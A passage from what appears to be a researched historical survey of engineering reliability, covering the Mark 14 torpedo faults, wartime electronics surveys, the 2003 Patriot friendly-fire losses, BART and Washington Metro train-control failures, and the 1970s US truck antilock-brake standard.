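| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | What revealed it | When the Navy acted |
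|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | The depth recorder had the same error as the depth control | Net firings, June 1942 | August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder fired early or not at all | Few live shots, mostly at one magnetic latitude | Patrol reports and decoded messages | June 1943 |
| Contact exploder jammed on square hits | Practice torpedoes never struck the target | Tinosa's attack and the cliff firings | About September 1943 |

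Overlapping faults can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose a torpedo has three faults, and each spoils half of the shots that would otherwise succeed. With all three present, one well-aimed shot in eight sinks a ship. Fixing one fault doubles the success rate to one in four, but captains still see three well-aimed shots in four fail and may well conclude that the repair did not work.

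### Why the reports did not convince the Bureau

Statistics also supported the Bureau's position. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, with over 600 hits. *Torpedoes* acknowledges that these figures were wrong, but notes that the Bureau received them from the fleet. Most duds were recorded as misses. Some captains also reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others using the same equipment in the same waters reported less than 10%, so the crews seemed to be the cause.

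Reports of sinkings were also unreliable. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that the Navy fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed to have sunk 211 ships. Japanese records examined after the war confirmed 109. The Navy had therefore used about 13 torpedoes for each ship sunk, while believing it had used about seven. Some captains knowingly made the record less accurate by disabling the magnetic exploder against orders and exaggerating the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each one.

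Several writers defend the Bureau, on different grounds. The most thorough revisionist account is Alpher's article in the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. Alpher, whose father worked on torpedo exploders during the war, uses documents declassified in 1996 to show that the Bureau sponsored substantially better exploders, with electric detonators and fewer moving parts. In his view, this shows that the Bureau was not unresponsive or bumbling. But the manuals he cites date from October 1944 and March 1945, a year or more after the fleet had found all three faults. They are good evidence that the Bureau improved its designs later in the war, but weak evidence of how it treated complaints in 1942. He also infers from manuals that certain equipment saw combat. For example, he found no specific report of submarines firing the electric Mark 18 torpedo in action, although according to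 the official history it made up at least 65% of the torpedoes they fired in the last six months of the war.

Milford defends the Bureau more narrowly. He condemns the refusal to check the complaints quickly, but he thinks submariners exaggerated their part in fixing the torpedo, and he credits the Bureau with responding promptly once the contact fault was known. The Bureau's tests in Chesapeake Bay found the same cause as Lockwood's, and the final repair combined the fleet's lighter pin with the Bureau's stronger spring.

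A third argument, made in *Damn the torpedoes*, a history from Montana State University, is that the Mark 14 was a risky, highly technical invention of a kind that is bound to fail at first, and that the Bureau's denial was inevitable. The German navy's experience partly supports this. German torpedoes had almost the same three faults, officials responded in much the same way, and a court martial convicted four senior officers. Japan's experience counts against it, because the Japanese navy fired live torpedoes at target ships in extensive trials before the war, and its torpedoes were reliable. But they were also simpler in one respect, since Japan relied on a large warhead and a contact exploder, so some of the difference in reliability comes from what each navy attempted.

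A shortage of money explains some of the missing tests but not all. As Matthews observes, Newport could have dropped dummy warheads from a crane to reproduce a square hit, which is roughly what Lockwood's men did in 1943. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, told Newport during the war that much of the work could have been done years earlier, even on peacetime funds. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

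### What the faults did to adoption

The Navy kept firing the Mark 14 throughout, because it had no better submarine torpedo and did not have enough even of those. By early 1944 the Mark 14 was reliable, and it stayed in service until 1980. The Bureau had improved versions of the magnetic exploder ready by the autumn of 1943, but submariners distrusted them. After April 1944 the exploder got no trials in service, so its makers could no longer show that they had fixed it. Still, when the Mark 18 torpedo arrived in 1943, most captains at first preferred the faulty weapon they knew. The Mark 18's batteries gave off explosive hydrogen, and it needed changes to the firing tubes.

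Unreliable aircraft torpedoes affected what the Navy bought. The Mark 13 often broke when it hit the water, so commanders told pilots to drop it low and slow, which exposed them to enemy fire. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the Japanese shot down nearly every American torpedo bomber, and none scored a hit. The Navy then put more dive bombers and fewer torpedo bombers on its carriers. Later trials showed that the restriction itself had been harmful, because the angle of entry mattered most and a low, slow drop made the torpedo strike the water too flat. By mid-1944, rings added around the torpedo's nose and tail allowed pilots to release it from 800 feet at 260 knots.

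### Surveys of wartime electronics

Military radios and radars were unreliable because they had so many parts, and rarely because of one hidden fault. They contained hundreds of vacuum tubes, the glass valves that did the work of today's transistors, and any of them could fail. *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) shows the effect of the number of parts with a simple calculation. If every part of a missile must work and each has a 99% chance of doing so, a missile with 50 parts works about 60% of the time and one with 300 parts works about 5% of the time.

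In December 1950 the Defense Department set up an Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment to survey the problem. Engineers still repeat striking figures from this period, often without a source. Most of them appear in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a handbook written for the Air Force. Some come from earlier sources, and several are weaker evidence than they seem.

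| Figure | Earliest source identified | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds of the Navy's shipboard electronics not working properly | Ad Hoc Group survey, cited by Carhart in 1952 | An estimate. Henney and colleagues give 70% of Navy electronics, for 1949 |
| Radio in trouble 14% of the time, sonar 48%, radar 84% | Ad Hoc Group, reported by Henney and colleagues | "In trouble" need not mean out of use |
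| 60% of airborne equipment damaged on arrival in the Far East | Henney and colleagues, 1956 | "Up to" 60%, published a decade after the war |
| 50% of equipment and spares spoiled in storage | Henney and colleagues, 1956 | "As much as" 50% |
| Upkeep cost more than design and manufacture | Henney and colleagues, describing 1950–51 | No ratio given |

Henney and colleagues support the last of these statements only in general terms, without the ratio that later writers often attach to it, such as two dollars of upkeep a year for each dollar's worth of equipment. Their other figures do suggest heavy costs. The Navy was issuing a million replacement parts a year to keep 160,000 pieces of equipment running, or about six parts for each piece. It also had to keep nine tubes in the supply line for every one in use. The Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free running from the electronics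 on its bombers. If failures came at random, a bomber would have had about a 61% chance of completing a ten-hour mission without an electronic failure.

The losses in shipping and storage happened before anyone switched the equipment on, so better circuits alone would not have prevented them. The equipment's reliability depended on packing, handling and protection from damp as well as on its design.

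From September 1951 to March 1953, the company Aeronautical Radio collected 45,013 tubes that mechanics had removed at eight bases. Cornell University had tested about 100,000 tubes from Aeronautical Radio and manufacturers by August 1954. (The contract for this work dates from April 1951, though some later histories date the work to 1947.) About 30% of the tubes Cornell tested had no defect by military standards. Mechanics were discarding good tubes, either because the fault was somewhere else or because the circuit needed performance beyond the tube's specification.

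Missile failures were harder still to diagnose, because the missiles destroyed themselves. After the war, American teams fired 68 captured German V-2 rockets, and 36 of them failed. Investigators found the cause of only six failures. In 14 cases they knew which part had failed but not why, and in 16 they knew only the general area. Germany had nevertheless fired about 2,700 V-2s at London and Antwerp, with a reliability of 75 or 80%. A weapon that fails one time in four may be acceptable to a government that wants to bombard a city and cannot do it with aircraft. It would be much less acceptable with an atomic warhead, and in the early 1950s an American general responsible for missile development said that the introduction of missiles into service depended mainly on the accuracy and reliability of their guidance and control.

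### The AGREE report

In 1952 the Defense Department replaced the Ad Hoc Group with a permanent body, the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). The earlier group had already asked for better failure data, numerical reliability requirements, and laboratory and field tests before full production. AGREE's June 1957 report, *Reliability of Military Electronic Equipment*, turned these aims into a procedure. The buyer would specify a minimum mean time between failures, and the maker would have to demonstrate it, to a stated level of statistical confidence, before the services accepted the equipment.

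The report also called for much longer tests. Environmental tests had typically lasted tens of hours, but AGREE wanted engineers to run new designs for thousands of hours while heating, cooling and vibrating them and switching them on and off, so that weak points would appear while the design was still easy to change. The aim was to achieve reliability growth before production rather than after. The approach became standard in American military contracts, though many systems still failed to meet their written requirements in the 1990s.

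### Built-in tests and false alarms

Mechanics still had to find out which unit in an aircraft had failed. Designers increasingly gave that job to built-in test equipment, which consists of circuits and software that check a system while it runs and report faults to the crew or the maintenance computer. It compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a limit. A tight limit causes false alarms from harmless fluctuations, while a loose one lets real faults go undetected.

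Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a unit fails on one flight in 1,000, and its built-in test catches 98% of failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights. In 1,000 flights, the test will report about one real failure and ten false ones. If mechanics remove the unit each time, the workshop will find no fault in about ten of every eleven units removed. Making the unit more reliable increases that proportion, because real failures become rarer while false alarms continue.

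The F-35 fighter, which has a very elaborate diagnostic system, shows how hard the problem remains. The Pentagon's operational test office reported for 2014 that F-35s in service averaged less than one flight hour between false alarms, against a requirement of 50. Crews and mechanics who get that many false alarms soon learn to discount the warnings, including the correct ones. If they instead replace every unit the system flags, they fill the workshops with working equipment and take spares away from aircraft that need them. Either way, the maintenance records become a poor guide to what is failing.

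### The Patriot losses of 2003

A false detection does more harm when the system can also fire. Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them by speed, height and flight path. It then either recommends an engagement to the crew or, in automatic mode, fires by itself. Engineers wrote its classification rules without using machine learning.

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, in findings published in 2004, said the Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should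 have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had few ways to check the classification. Patriot sent the aircraft a coded radio challenge, which a friendly transponder should answer, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the false classification. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, apparently without warning the aircrew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to the wider air picture and depended on voice messages relayed through a neighbouring unit. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified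 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, mistaking it for a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. By then batteries were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution against automatic firing. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered the launchers made ready to respond to an apparent missile. The system was still in automatic mode, and it fired. The precaution limited when the system could act but did not change how it identified targets.

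The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report and judged the system a success against Iraqi ballistic missiles. But there were only nine engagements with those missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. The units had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to cause deaths. The transponder system had also performed badly in many exercises over the years but still had no design fix, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pressed for a thorough repair.

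The Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training to support them. It had found that largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted, and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. However, a ballistic missile may leave a crew only seconds to approve a shot. Approval also protects friendly pilots only if the crew has information that the computer lacks, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had almost no such information.

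## Engineering and accident investigations: automatic train control

Railways had been detecting trains electrically for about a century when San Francisco and Washington opened metros whose trains largely drove themselves. On both systems, the equipment sometimes failed to detect a train. Both kept carrying passengers but restricted the automation. Washington's restrictions lasted more than 15 years.

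Investigators can often explain such failures in detail, because the equipment is usually still in its racks after a collision and computers may hold years of records of how it behaved. But their reports, like the military histories, contain little about similar equipment that worked.

### How a track circuit detects a train

A railway divides its track into sections called blocks and keeps trains out of any block that another train occupies. A track circuit shows whether a block is occupied. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a study for the US Congress, describes the simplest kind. A battery at one end of the block sends current along one rail, through a relay at the other end, and back along the other rail. The relay is a switch whose electromagnet holds up a metal arm as long as current flows. When a train enters the block, its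 wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current away from the relay. The magnet weakens, the arm falls, and the signal changes from clear to occupied.

The design is fail-safe because a broken rail, a dead battery or a burnt-out relay also makes the arm fall. Detection can still go wrong in two ways:

| | Block is empty | Train is in the block |
|---|---|---|
| **Relay arm up (clear)** | Correct | Missed train: the next train may hit it |
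| **Relay arm down (occupied)** | False detection: trains stop for nothing | Correct |

Most simple faults make the system detect a train that isn't there. It misses a train only if the arm stays up when it should fall, for example because of poor electrical contact between wheels and rails, or a stray signal that resembles the real one.

Automatic train protection uses the track circuits to keep trains apart and limit their speed. Automatic train operation does the driving, including the stops at stations. On a railway with protection but no automatic operation, a driver works the controls and the equipment intervenes if the train goes too fast. BART and the Washington Metro had both systems.

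### BART's first accident

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened its first section in September 1972. Its planners wanted trains every 90 seconds at speeds of up to 80 mph. According to *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (Hickman, 1994), they chose an untested control system to achieve this and specified what it should do rather than how to build it. This made thorough testing especially important.

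Three of BART's engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, warned that the control system was not getting adequate testing or supervision. They took their concerns to a board member, and BART fired them in March 1972. Hickman writes that serious safety and reliability problems appeared in tests before the opening, but that politicians were pressing BART to start service.

In October 1972, less than a month after the opening, a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont station, causing only minor injuries. Investigators traced the accident to a crystal oscillator, a component that produces a steady frequency. The train's electronics represented the commanded speed as a frequency and compared it with a frequency from a speed sensor. The faulty crystal produced a frequency that represented too high a speed. A relay that loses power falls to its safe position, but a faulty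 oscillator can run too fast or too slow, and the wrong frequency can look like a valid command.

BART's remedy was a second speed-control circuit to check the first. Better maintenance might also have prevented the accident, according to *Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control* (Turner, 1978), an account of a later effort to repair the system. Westinghouse, the supplier, had specified extensive tests for the equipment on the trains, but BART abandoned them because they were awkward to carry out, so mechanics did not find the fault.

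Turner also describes a design fault that could make a train read a higher speed than the track had sent. The track sent each command as six binary digits, and the train's equipment read a 0 whenever it did not detect a 1. Its filters kept oscillating, or "ringing", briefly after each 1, so it could misread a following 0 as a 1. In BART's code, misreading the fifth digit this way would change 100101, which meant 27 mph, to 100111, which meant 70 mph. The equipment checked that two successive codes agreed, but that is little protection against a distortion that recurs in every code.

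The Fremont accident led several bodies to investigate BART, including the state's Public Utilities Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. They found a more basic problem. The track circuits did not always detect trains, because the wheels and axles sometimes diverted too little of the signal. *Bigger bugs in Bart?* (Friedlander, 1973) reports that a study by the research institute Battelle also identified possible dangers if several detection circuits failed at once. Friedlander concluded that BART would have to modify and redesign the control system before it could run a full service safely.

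### Keeping trains a station apart

As an interim measure, BART left much more space between trains. Its central computer kept them at least one station apart, about two miles on average. If a track circuit failed to detect a train, the next train would still be a long way behind.

The rule greatly reduced capacity. A train averaging 40 mph takes three minutes to cover two miles, so the rule alone made it impossible to run trains every 90 seconds. In the mid-1970s trains ran through San Francisco and the tunnel under the bay every six minutes, or ten an hour instead of the planned 40. The rule also prevented trains from using a single track in both directions to get around a breakdown. One train with a control fault therefore slowed the whole line until that train reached a siding or a yard.

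Passenger trains did not run through the tunnel until September 1974, two years after the first section opened. Allowing trains to run closer together took longer. In 1973 BART began designing a backup that used small computers at the stations to check that trains moved through the blocks in a possible order. After a train entered a block, the computer would keep the block closed until the train was detected further along. BART had installed and tested this equipment by the time the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1976, but the state commission had not approved it. In 1978 Turner wrote that it would "soon" be in use, so the spacing rule was still in force almost six years after the opening.

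Service had improved by BART's 15th anniversary in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *BART on Track* gives an average time of 3 minutes 45 seconds for the trip under the bay, compared with 6 to 12 minutes a decade earlier. The newspaper may have confused journey times with the intervals between trains, because the older figures match the intervals in the 1970s.

### How much of the trouble came from automation

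BART's service was poor because it had too few working cars, as well as because of the spacing rule. From May 1974 to January 1975 only slightly more than half the fleet was available at any time. In an average week BART could use 71 of the 148 cars that carried the control electronics, and it lost about eight more between Monday and Friday. About a third of the trains that went out in the morning broke down before the end of the day.

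Delays therefore grew during the day. In 13 sample weeks between August 1973 and August 1974, the average delay across the system was 7 minutes at 7:00 a.m. and 27 minutes at 4:30 p.m. BART sent out an average of 156 trains in each of those weeks. It had eight delays of more than ten minutes, and 22 trains ran with too few cars.

Train control caused only part of this. Of the 11,774 failures that BART recorded on its cars between January 1974 and January 1975, 11% were in the control equipment, compared with 35% in propulsion, 14% in car bodies and 12% in friction brakes. Those figures exclude the control equipment beside the track and in the control centre, which failed another 1,604 times, or about six times each working day, and one such failure could disrupt every train in the area.

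The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the main problem was the complexity of new equipment in general. New York's subway supports this view. Its trains had almost no automatic control equipment on board, yet the newest cars in service averaged only 421 hours between failures, compared with 4,048 for cars bought in 1962. The newest cars did carry some signalling equipment, but New York had switched it off because the matching trackside equipment was not ready.

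Repairs were also difficult. When BART set up a task force in 1975, technicians were finding no fault to explain half of the train-control failures that occurred in service. Turner explains that nobody had worked out how far each component could vary before the whole system stopped working, so parts that had each passed their own test could fail when put together. Technicians resorted to swapping circuit boards at random, and a car might return to the workshop several days in a row with the same problem.

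The design fix for the misread speed codes shows how little a short trial can reveal in such a system. Westinghouse tested the change on four cars for three months and detected no failures. BART began installing it across the fleet in June 1975 and within two months found that many of the modified sets did not work reliably. Differences in components between cars caused the problem, and the trial had covered only four combinations. To keep trains running, engineers temporarily made the circuits accept weaker signals, which reduced the safety margin. Installation reached the last car in March 1977.

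BART had promised 250,000 trips a day by 1975, but ridership had grown to only about 140,000 by the time of the Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *BART's First Five Years* (1979). Hickman thinks that the accidents and breakdowns damaged public confidence. But they cannot explain the whole shortfall, since ridership was still below 250,000 in 1987, after BART had solved most of its mechanical problems.

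BART still uses track circuits and a control system that date from 1972. In May 2025 a fault in network equipment prevented control centre staff from seeing the track circuits, and BART stopped the entire system for about five hours. The local news site Richmondside reports that the faulty equipment was not part of the train control system. Stopping was the safe response, but thousands of people had to find another way to travel.

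As the system aged, it developed new reliability problems. BART told the federal government that train control accounted for 10% to 20% of its delayed trains in 2017, and that spare parts were hard to find. In 2020 it awarded the Japanese company Hitachi an $800 million contract for a replacement in which trains report their positions by radio. As of 2025, BART expected to finish the work in 2029 or 2030. The new system should also let trains run closer together, because the existing track circuits show only which block a train is in, and a block may be hundreds of feet long.

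### How Washington lost a stopped train

On 22 June 2009 a Metrorail train in Washington ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the collision to a track circuit.

Metrorail's track circuits use a coded signal instead of a battery's steady current. A transmitter in an equipment room sends the signal into the rails at one end of the block, and a receiver in the same room picks it up from the other end. At Fort Totten, the transmitter's transistors also produced unwanted pulses, an effect called parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack rather than the rails. They had the same rhythm as the real signal, so the receiver accepted them even when a train was blocking that signal. The relay stayed up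 and the block appeared empty.

Five days before the collision, a crew replaced a part between the rails with one from another manufacturer and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within its design limits. When investigators tested the equipment, the pulses kept the system from detecting a train at 55% power, but not at 30% or 60%.

For the next five days the circuit missed almost every train. A train received speed commands only in a block that had detected it, so each missed train lost its command and began to slow down. Most had enough speed to coast into the next block, which detected them and resumed sending speed commands. There is no record that any driver reported the interruption.

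On 22 June, a train that congestion had slowed to about 25 mph stopped entirely inside the faulty block. The control system treated the block as empty and signalled the train behind to accelerate to 55 mph. Its driver could not see the stopped train until she rounded a curve, and she applied the emergency brake too late to avoid hitting it.

Metrorail's system calculated speed commands from the current state of the track circuits and did not use data on where trains had been a moment earlier. If the circuits stopped detecting a train, the system could therefore treat the track as empty. BART developed station computers in the 1970s to catch this error, and similar logic would probably have held the second train back.

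### Why earlier warnings went unheeded

Metrorail nearly had the same accident four years earlier. In June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. Both following trains were under automatic control, and their drivers stopped them by hand. The drivers estimated that they stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short of a collision.

Engineers learned from computer records that the Rosslyn circuit had failed to detect the trains, but they never established why. They suspected a short circuit between two cables. The fault disappeared when they cut a tie holding the cables together, and they then replaced every component of the circuit. One engineer kept the old modules in his office, but his test instrument could not measure frequencies high enough to show the parasitic oscillation that investigators found in them in 2009. Records showed that the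 circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The engineers produced two good precautions, one of which was a better test. Technicians normally check a track circuit by laying a wire across the rails to imitate a train's axle. The Rosslyn circuit could detect the wire near its ends but not in the middle, so a 2005 bulletin added a test in the middle. None of the technicians interviewed in 2009 knew about this procedure, and their standard instructions, from 1982, required a test at one end only. The crew leader at Fort Totten recalled testing at three points with no failures, but the records were not enough to confirm this, and the circuit there failed in the middle when it was tested after the collision.

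The other precaution was a computer program that searched the records for trains that had disappeared. The engineers ran it every week for about a year, then passed it to the maintenance department with advice to run it monthly. A manager later found no documents showing that anyone had done so.

False alarms in the control centre hid the real ones. Track circuits set off about 8,000 alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and roughly 100 of the 3,000 circuits caused most of them. Metrorail classed these alarms as minor, so they disappeared after a minute if nobody acknowledged them. When a train went undetected for 30 seconds, the software deleted it from the display without an alarm. The designers added this rule because the software created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week, but it could also remove a real train.

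Maintenance staff also had reason to suspect the Fort Totten circuit. On the day of the replacement, the crew saw it switch repeatedly between clear and occupied and told the maintenance desk, which opened a work order. Nobody acted on the order in the next five days, while staff completed 48 others, mostly for faults that stopped controllers from setting routes. The crew's supervisor told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." A false clear signal did not hold up traffic, so it got less attention than a fault that did.

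Replacing parts did not always fix a faulty circuit. Another circuit near Fort Totten began failing to detect trains in December 2007. Crews adjusted it or changed its parts several times, but the problem continued until August 2009, when they replaced the transmitter and receiver modules. Metrorail had planned to replace the modules in the Fort Totten equipment room the week of the collision.

### The return of automatic operation

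Metrorail put its drivers back in control after the collision. This did not repair the fault, because in both manual and automatic operation the track circuits missed trains and the protection equipment relied on those circuits. A driver operating the second train by hand would have received the same false permission to go at 55 mph, but might have approached more slowly. The NTSB noted that people come to trust automation that has always worked, and are slow to notice when it fails.

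Automatic operation returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, 15 and a half years after the collision, but that delay is a poor measure of how long the track circuits took to fix. According to *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*, in the railway magazine *Trains*, the automatic driving equipment turned out not to be at fault, but Metrorail left it off while dealing with other safety problems.

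To bring back automatic train operation, Metrorail had to satisfy the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent regulator. The commission reviewed the safety certification for each line and approved the Red Line on 9 December 2024. Trains then began to stop in the wrong place at platforms. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reports about 220 such overruns on the Red Line between December and April, compared with 144 on the whole system in 2023. Some overruns were as short as a foot, but longer ones can leave passengers unable to use some doors.

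Metrorail introduced countermeasures on 31 December. In February the regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, checked them by visiting a drivers' training class unannounced (*ATO Training Inspection*, 2025). In April the commission held back the other lines because of the overruns. It approved the Green and Yellow Lines in May, and by June 2025 the whole system was running automatically, 16 years after the collision. Drivers still take over in bad weather, when trains share a single track, and when people are working on the line.

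The transit authority reported no safety problems in the first months of automatic operation, according to a statement quoted in Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*. It also said that end-to-end Red Line trips had become eight minutes shorter, partly because trains had returned to their original top speeds. This suggests how much time passengers had lost during the years of manual driving.

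BART let its trains drive themselves while putting more space between them. This reduced capacity but directly addressed the danger of trains going undetected. Washington instead stopped automatic driving, which had not caused the collision, and had to deal with the track circuits separately. In late 2009 its technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 with the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. In eight of those, the oscillation was strong enough to need correction. The NTSB recommended removing every module of that type.

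### An automated line that ran on time

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1976 study also examined railways that had not had a notorious failure. This makes it a useful check on accident reports, which alone would suggest that automated metros are bound to start badly. One of these railways, the Lindenwold Line between Philadelphia and the New Jersey suburbs, opened in 1969 with automatic protection, automatic driving and one employee on each train. Almost 99% of its trains ran on time.

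The Lindenwold Line's equipment was not especially reliable. Its cars averaged about 24 hours of running between failures serious enough to take them out of service, and its train-control equipment averaged about 227 hours. But its designers had used conventional technology, whereas BART's had tried new methods of control. The line was also only 14 miles long, compared with BART's 71 miles of branching routes, so a breakdown could delay fewer other trains.

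## Court and rulemaking records: antilock brakes on American trucks

In 1975 a federal safety standard introduced requirements that in effect forced truck makers to fit antilock brakes on new heavy trucks in the United States. Operators reported that many of the systems were failing, and in 1978 an appeals court struck down those requirements. Truck makers did not have to fit antilock brakes again until 1997.

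Most of the evidence comes from court opinions and the notices that regulators publish when they make rules. These contain complaints, replies and official reasons in unusual detail. But each party chose evidence that helped its case, and the judges had to decide whether the regulator had acted reasonably, not how often the brakes failed. The documents also reveal little about anyone's private motives.

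### How antilock brakes work on a truck

A wheel that locks under braking slides, and a sliding tyre loses its sideways grip. If the front wheels lock, the driver cannot steer. If the tractor's rear wheels lock, the tractor can jackknife, swinging round until it hits its own trailer. Trucks are more prone to wheel lock than cars because their brakes have to be strong enough for a full load, which makes them too strong for an empty truck on a wet road.

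*Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (Days, Hunger and colleagues) describes the three main parts of an antilock system. A sensor at the wheel or inside the axle sends an electrical signal that varies with the wheel's speed. An electronic control unit monitors the signals and, if a wheel starts to lock, operates a valve that lowers the air pressure on the brake until the wheel turns freely again.

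An antilock system can fail in two ways. It can fail to release the brake on a locking wheel, which leaves the truck with ordinary brakes. This fault is latent because the system does nothing during gentle braking, so the driver may not notice it until an emergency. The system can also release a brake when no wheel is locking, which reduces the truck's braking power.

Antilock brakes are hard to keep working on a truck with a trailer. Operators couple trailers to different tractors, so the trailer's power passes through a plug that drivers connect by hand. Moving steering gear can pinch a sensor wire, a faulty wheel bearing can knock a sensor out of adjustment, and oil in the compressed air can clog a valve. Mechanics met all of these problems in trials around 1990, according to *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), a notice from the National Highway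 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Radio interference could also make the electronics of the 1970s release the brakes repeatedly during a stop.

### What Standard 121 required

NHTSA issued its air-brake rule, Standard 121, in 1971. A truck had to stop from 60 mph within 245 feet on a dry road, without leaving a 12-foot lane and without locking any wheel for more than a moment. The standard did not explicitly require antilock brakes. But large trucks had been taking much longer to stop, so makers needed stronger brakes, especially at the front, and stronger brakes lock wheels more easily. Most makers told the agency that they could meet both the stopping-distance and wheel-lock requirements only with antilock.

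The agency postponed the standard several times, partly to allow longer trials, before applying it to trailers in January 1975 and to trucks in March. It also increased the permitted stopping distance in steps, to 293 feet in 1976. Mass-producing good trucks had proved harder than building a few. General Motors found that similar trucks could differ by 20% in stopping distance because their brake components varied. To make sure every truck passed, manufacturers fitted stronger brakes than an average truck needed.

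### Failures on the road

Complaints about antilock systems began in early 1974, before the standard took effect. *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Ely, 1978), the appeals court's opinion, lists electrical faults, failed valves, radio interference and trouble with the warning lamp. Some lamps stayed dark when the antilock system had failed. Others flashed continuously, and some drivers and fleet managers disconnected them. The bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

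Three spot checks suggested that many antilock systems were not working. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, told a hearing in October 1975 that 65% of the antilock devices on the trailers it had checked were malfunctioning. In March 1976 the company surveyed trailers again for a congressional subcommittee and found faults on 48% of them. General Motors had found 59% of systems out of order, although it had asked users to report defects.

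Ely acknowledged that these checks covered few vehicles. The letter he cites for the General Motors figure also dates from April 1974, almost a year before trucks had to comply. Even so, the figures imply a very high failure rate. If the trailers in the March 1976 survey had been in service since the standard began 14 months earlier, and nobody had repaired their antilock systems, between 4% and 5% of the working systems would have had to fail each month. The rate would have been even higher if the trailers were newer, although some of the faults probably dated from the factory.

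In 1974, NHTSA concluded that antilock brakes were about as reliable as other truck equipment. It relied on manufacturers' records covering millions of miles, in which no crash was attributed to the brakes. But a driver who skids may not know that the antilock system has failed, so these records were weak evidence of reliability.

In April 1978, PACCAR, the maker of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, recalled 4,969 vehicles whose axle controllers might have contained the wrong amplifier (NHTSA recall 78V076000, *Paccar Incorporated*). In a controller with this defect, the failure of a certain capacitor would disable both the brakes on that axle and the warning light meant to report the malfunction, which is an example of a common-cause failure. The record lists no crashes. Makers have more recently used the same recall procedure to correct safety defects in driverless cars.

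### The suspensions of 1976

After a public hearing on the complaints, NHTSA suspended the standard for buses for a year from January 1976, citing the erratic behaviour of their antilock equipment. It kept the standard in force for trucks and trailers.

PACCAR, the American Trucking Associations (ATA) and a group representing builders of truck bodies had already challenged the standard in court. On 16 January 1976 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended it for at least 60 days. Justice Rehnquist (1976) lifted the suspension on 2 February in *Coleman, Secretary of Transportation v. PACCAR Inc. et al*. The appeals judges had told the parties that they did not understand the arguments. Rehnquist reasoned that the judges therefore could not have found that the truck makers were likely to win. He also accepted the government's warning that makers could use the 60 days to build enough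 trucks without antilock to meet demand for up to a year.

The warning was realistic. *Chaos in USA*, a report published that February in the British trade magazine Commercial Motor, describes makers immediately starting to build vehicles without antilock systems, whose high cost had held down sales.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The court ruled on 17 April 1978. Ely rejected the argument that nobody had shown a need for better truck brakes, and called the standard's goals reasonable. But he found that manufacturers had run into unforeseen problems, and that the standard had therefore been "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect.

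His main criticism was that the faults appeared in use, but NHTSA had relied on other kinds of evidence: assurances from some manufacturers, the absence of crash reports, and tests of just three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. The agency's lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing since the standard took effect. Its evidence did not show whether the faults were confined to certain antilock models or vehicle types.

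Ely also thought that the standard might have made some trucks more dangerous. When antilock failed on a truck built to Standard 121, the driver was left with unusually strong front brakes and no protection against locking them, whereas the same failure on an older design left the driver with ordinary brakes. NHTSA would need convincing data on the reliability and safety of antilock-equipped vehicles in use before it could require antilock again, but the court did not specify an acceptable failure rate or the length of a trial.

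| Requirement | Result of the decision |
|---|---|
| Stopping distances from 60 mph | Invalid |
| No wheel locked for more than a moment | Invalid, as NHTSA interpreted the opinion |
| Test surfaces defined by "skid number", a measure of friction | Objective but not practicable, because a surface's friction changes with time and use |
| Road tests as the only stated way for small firms to show due care | NHTSA had to specify an alternative |
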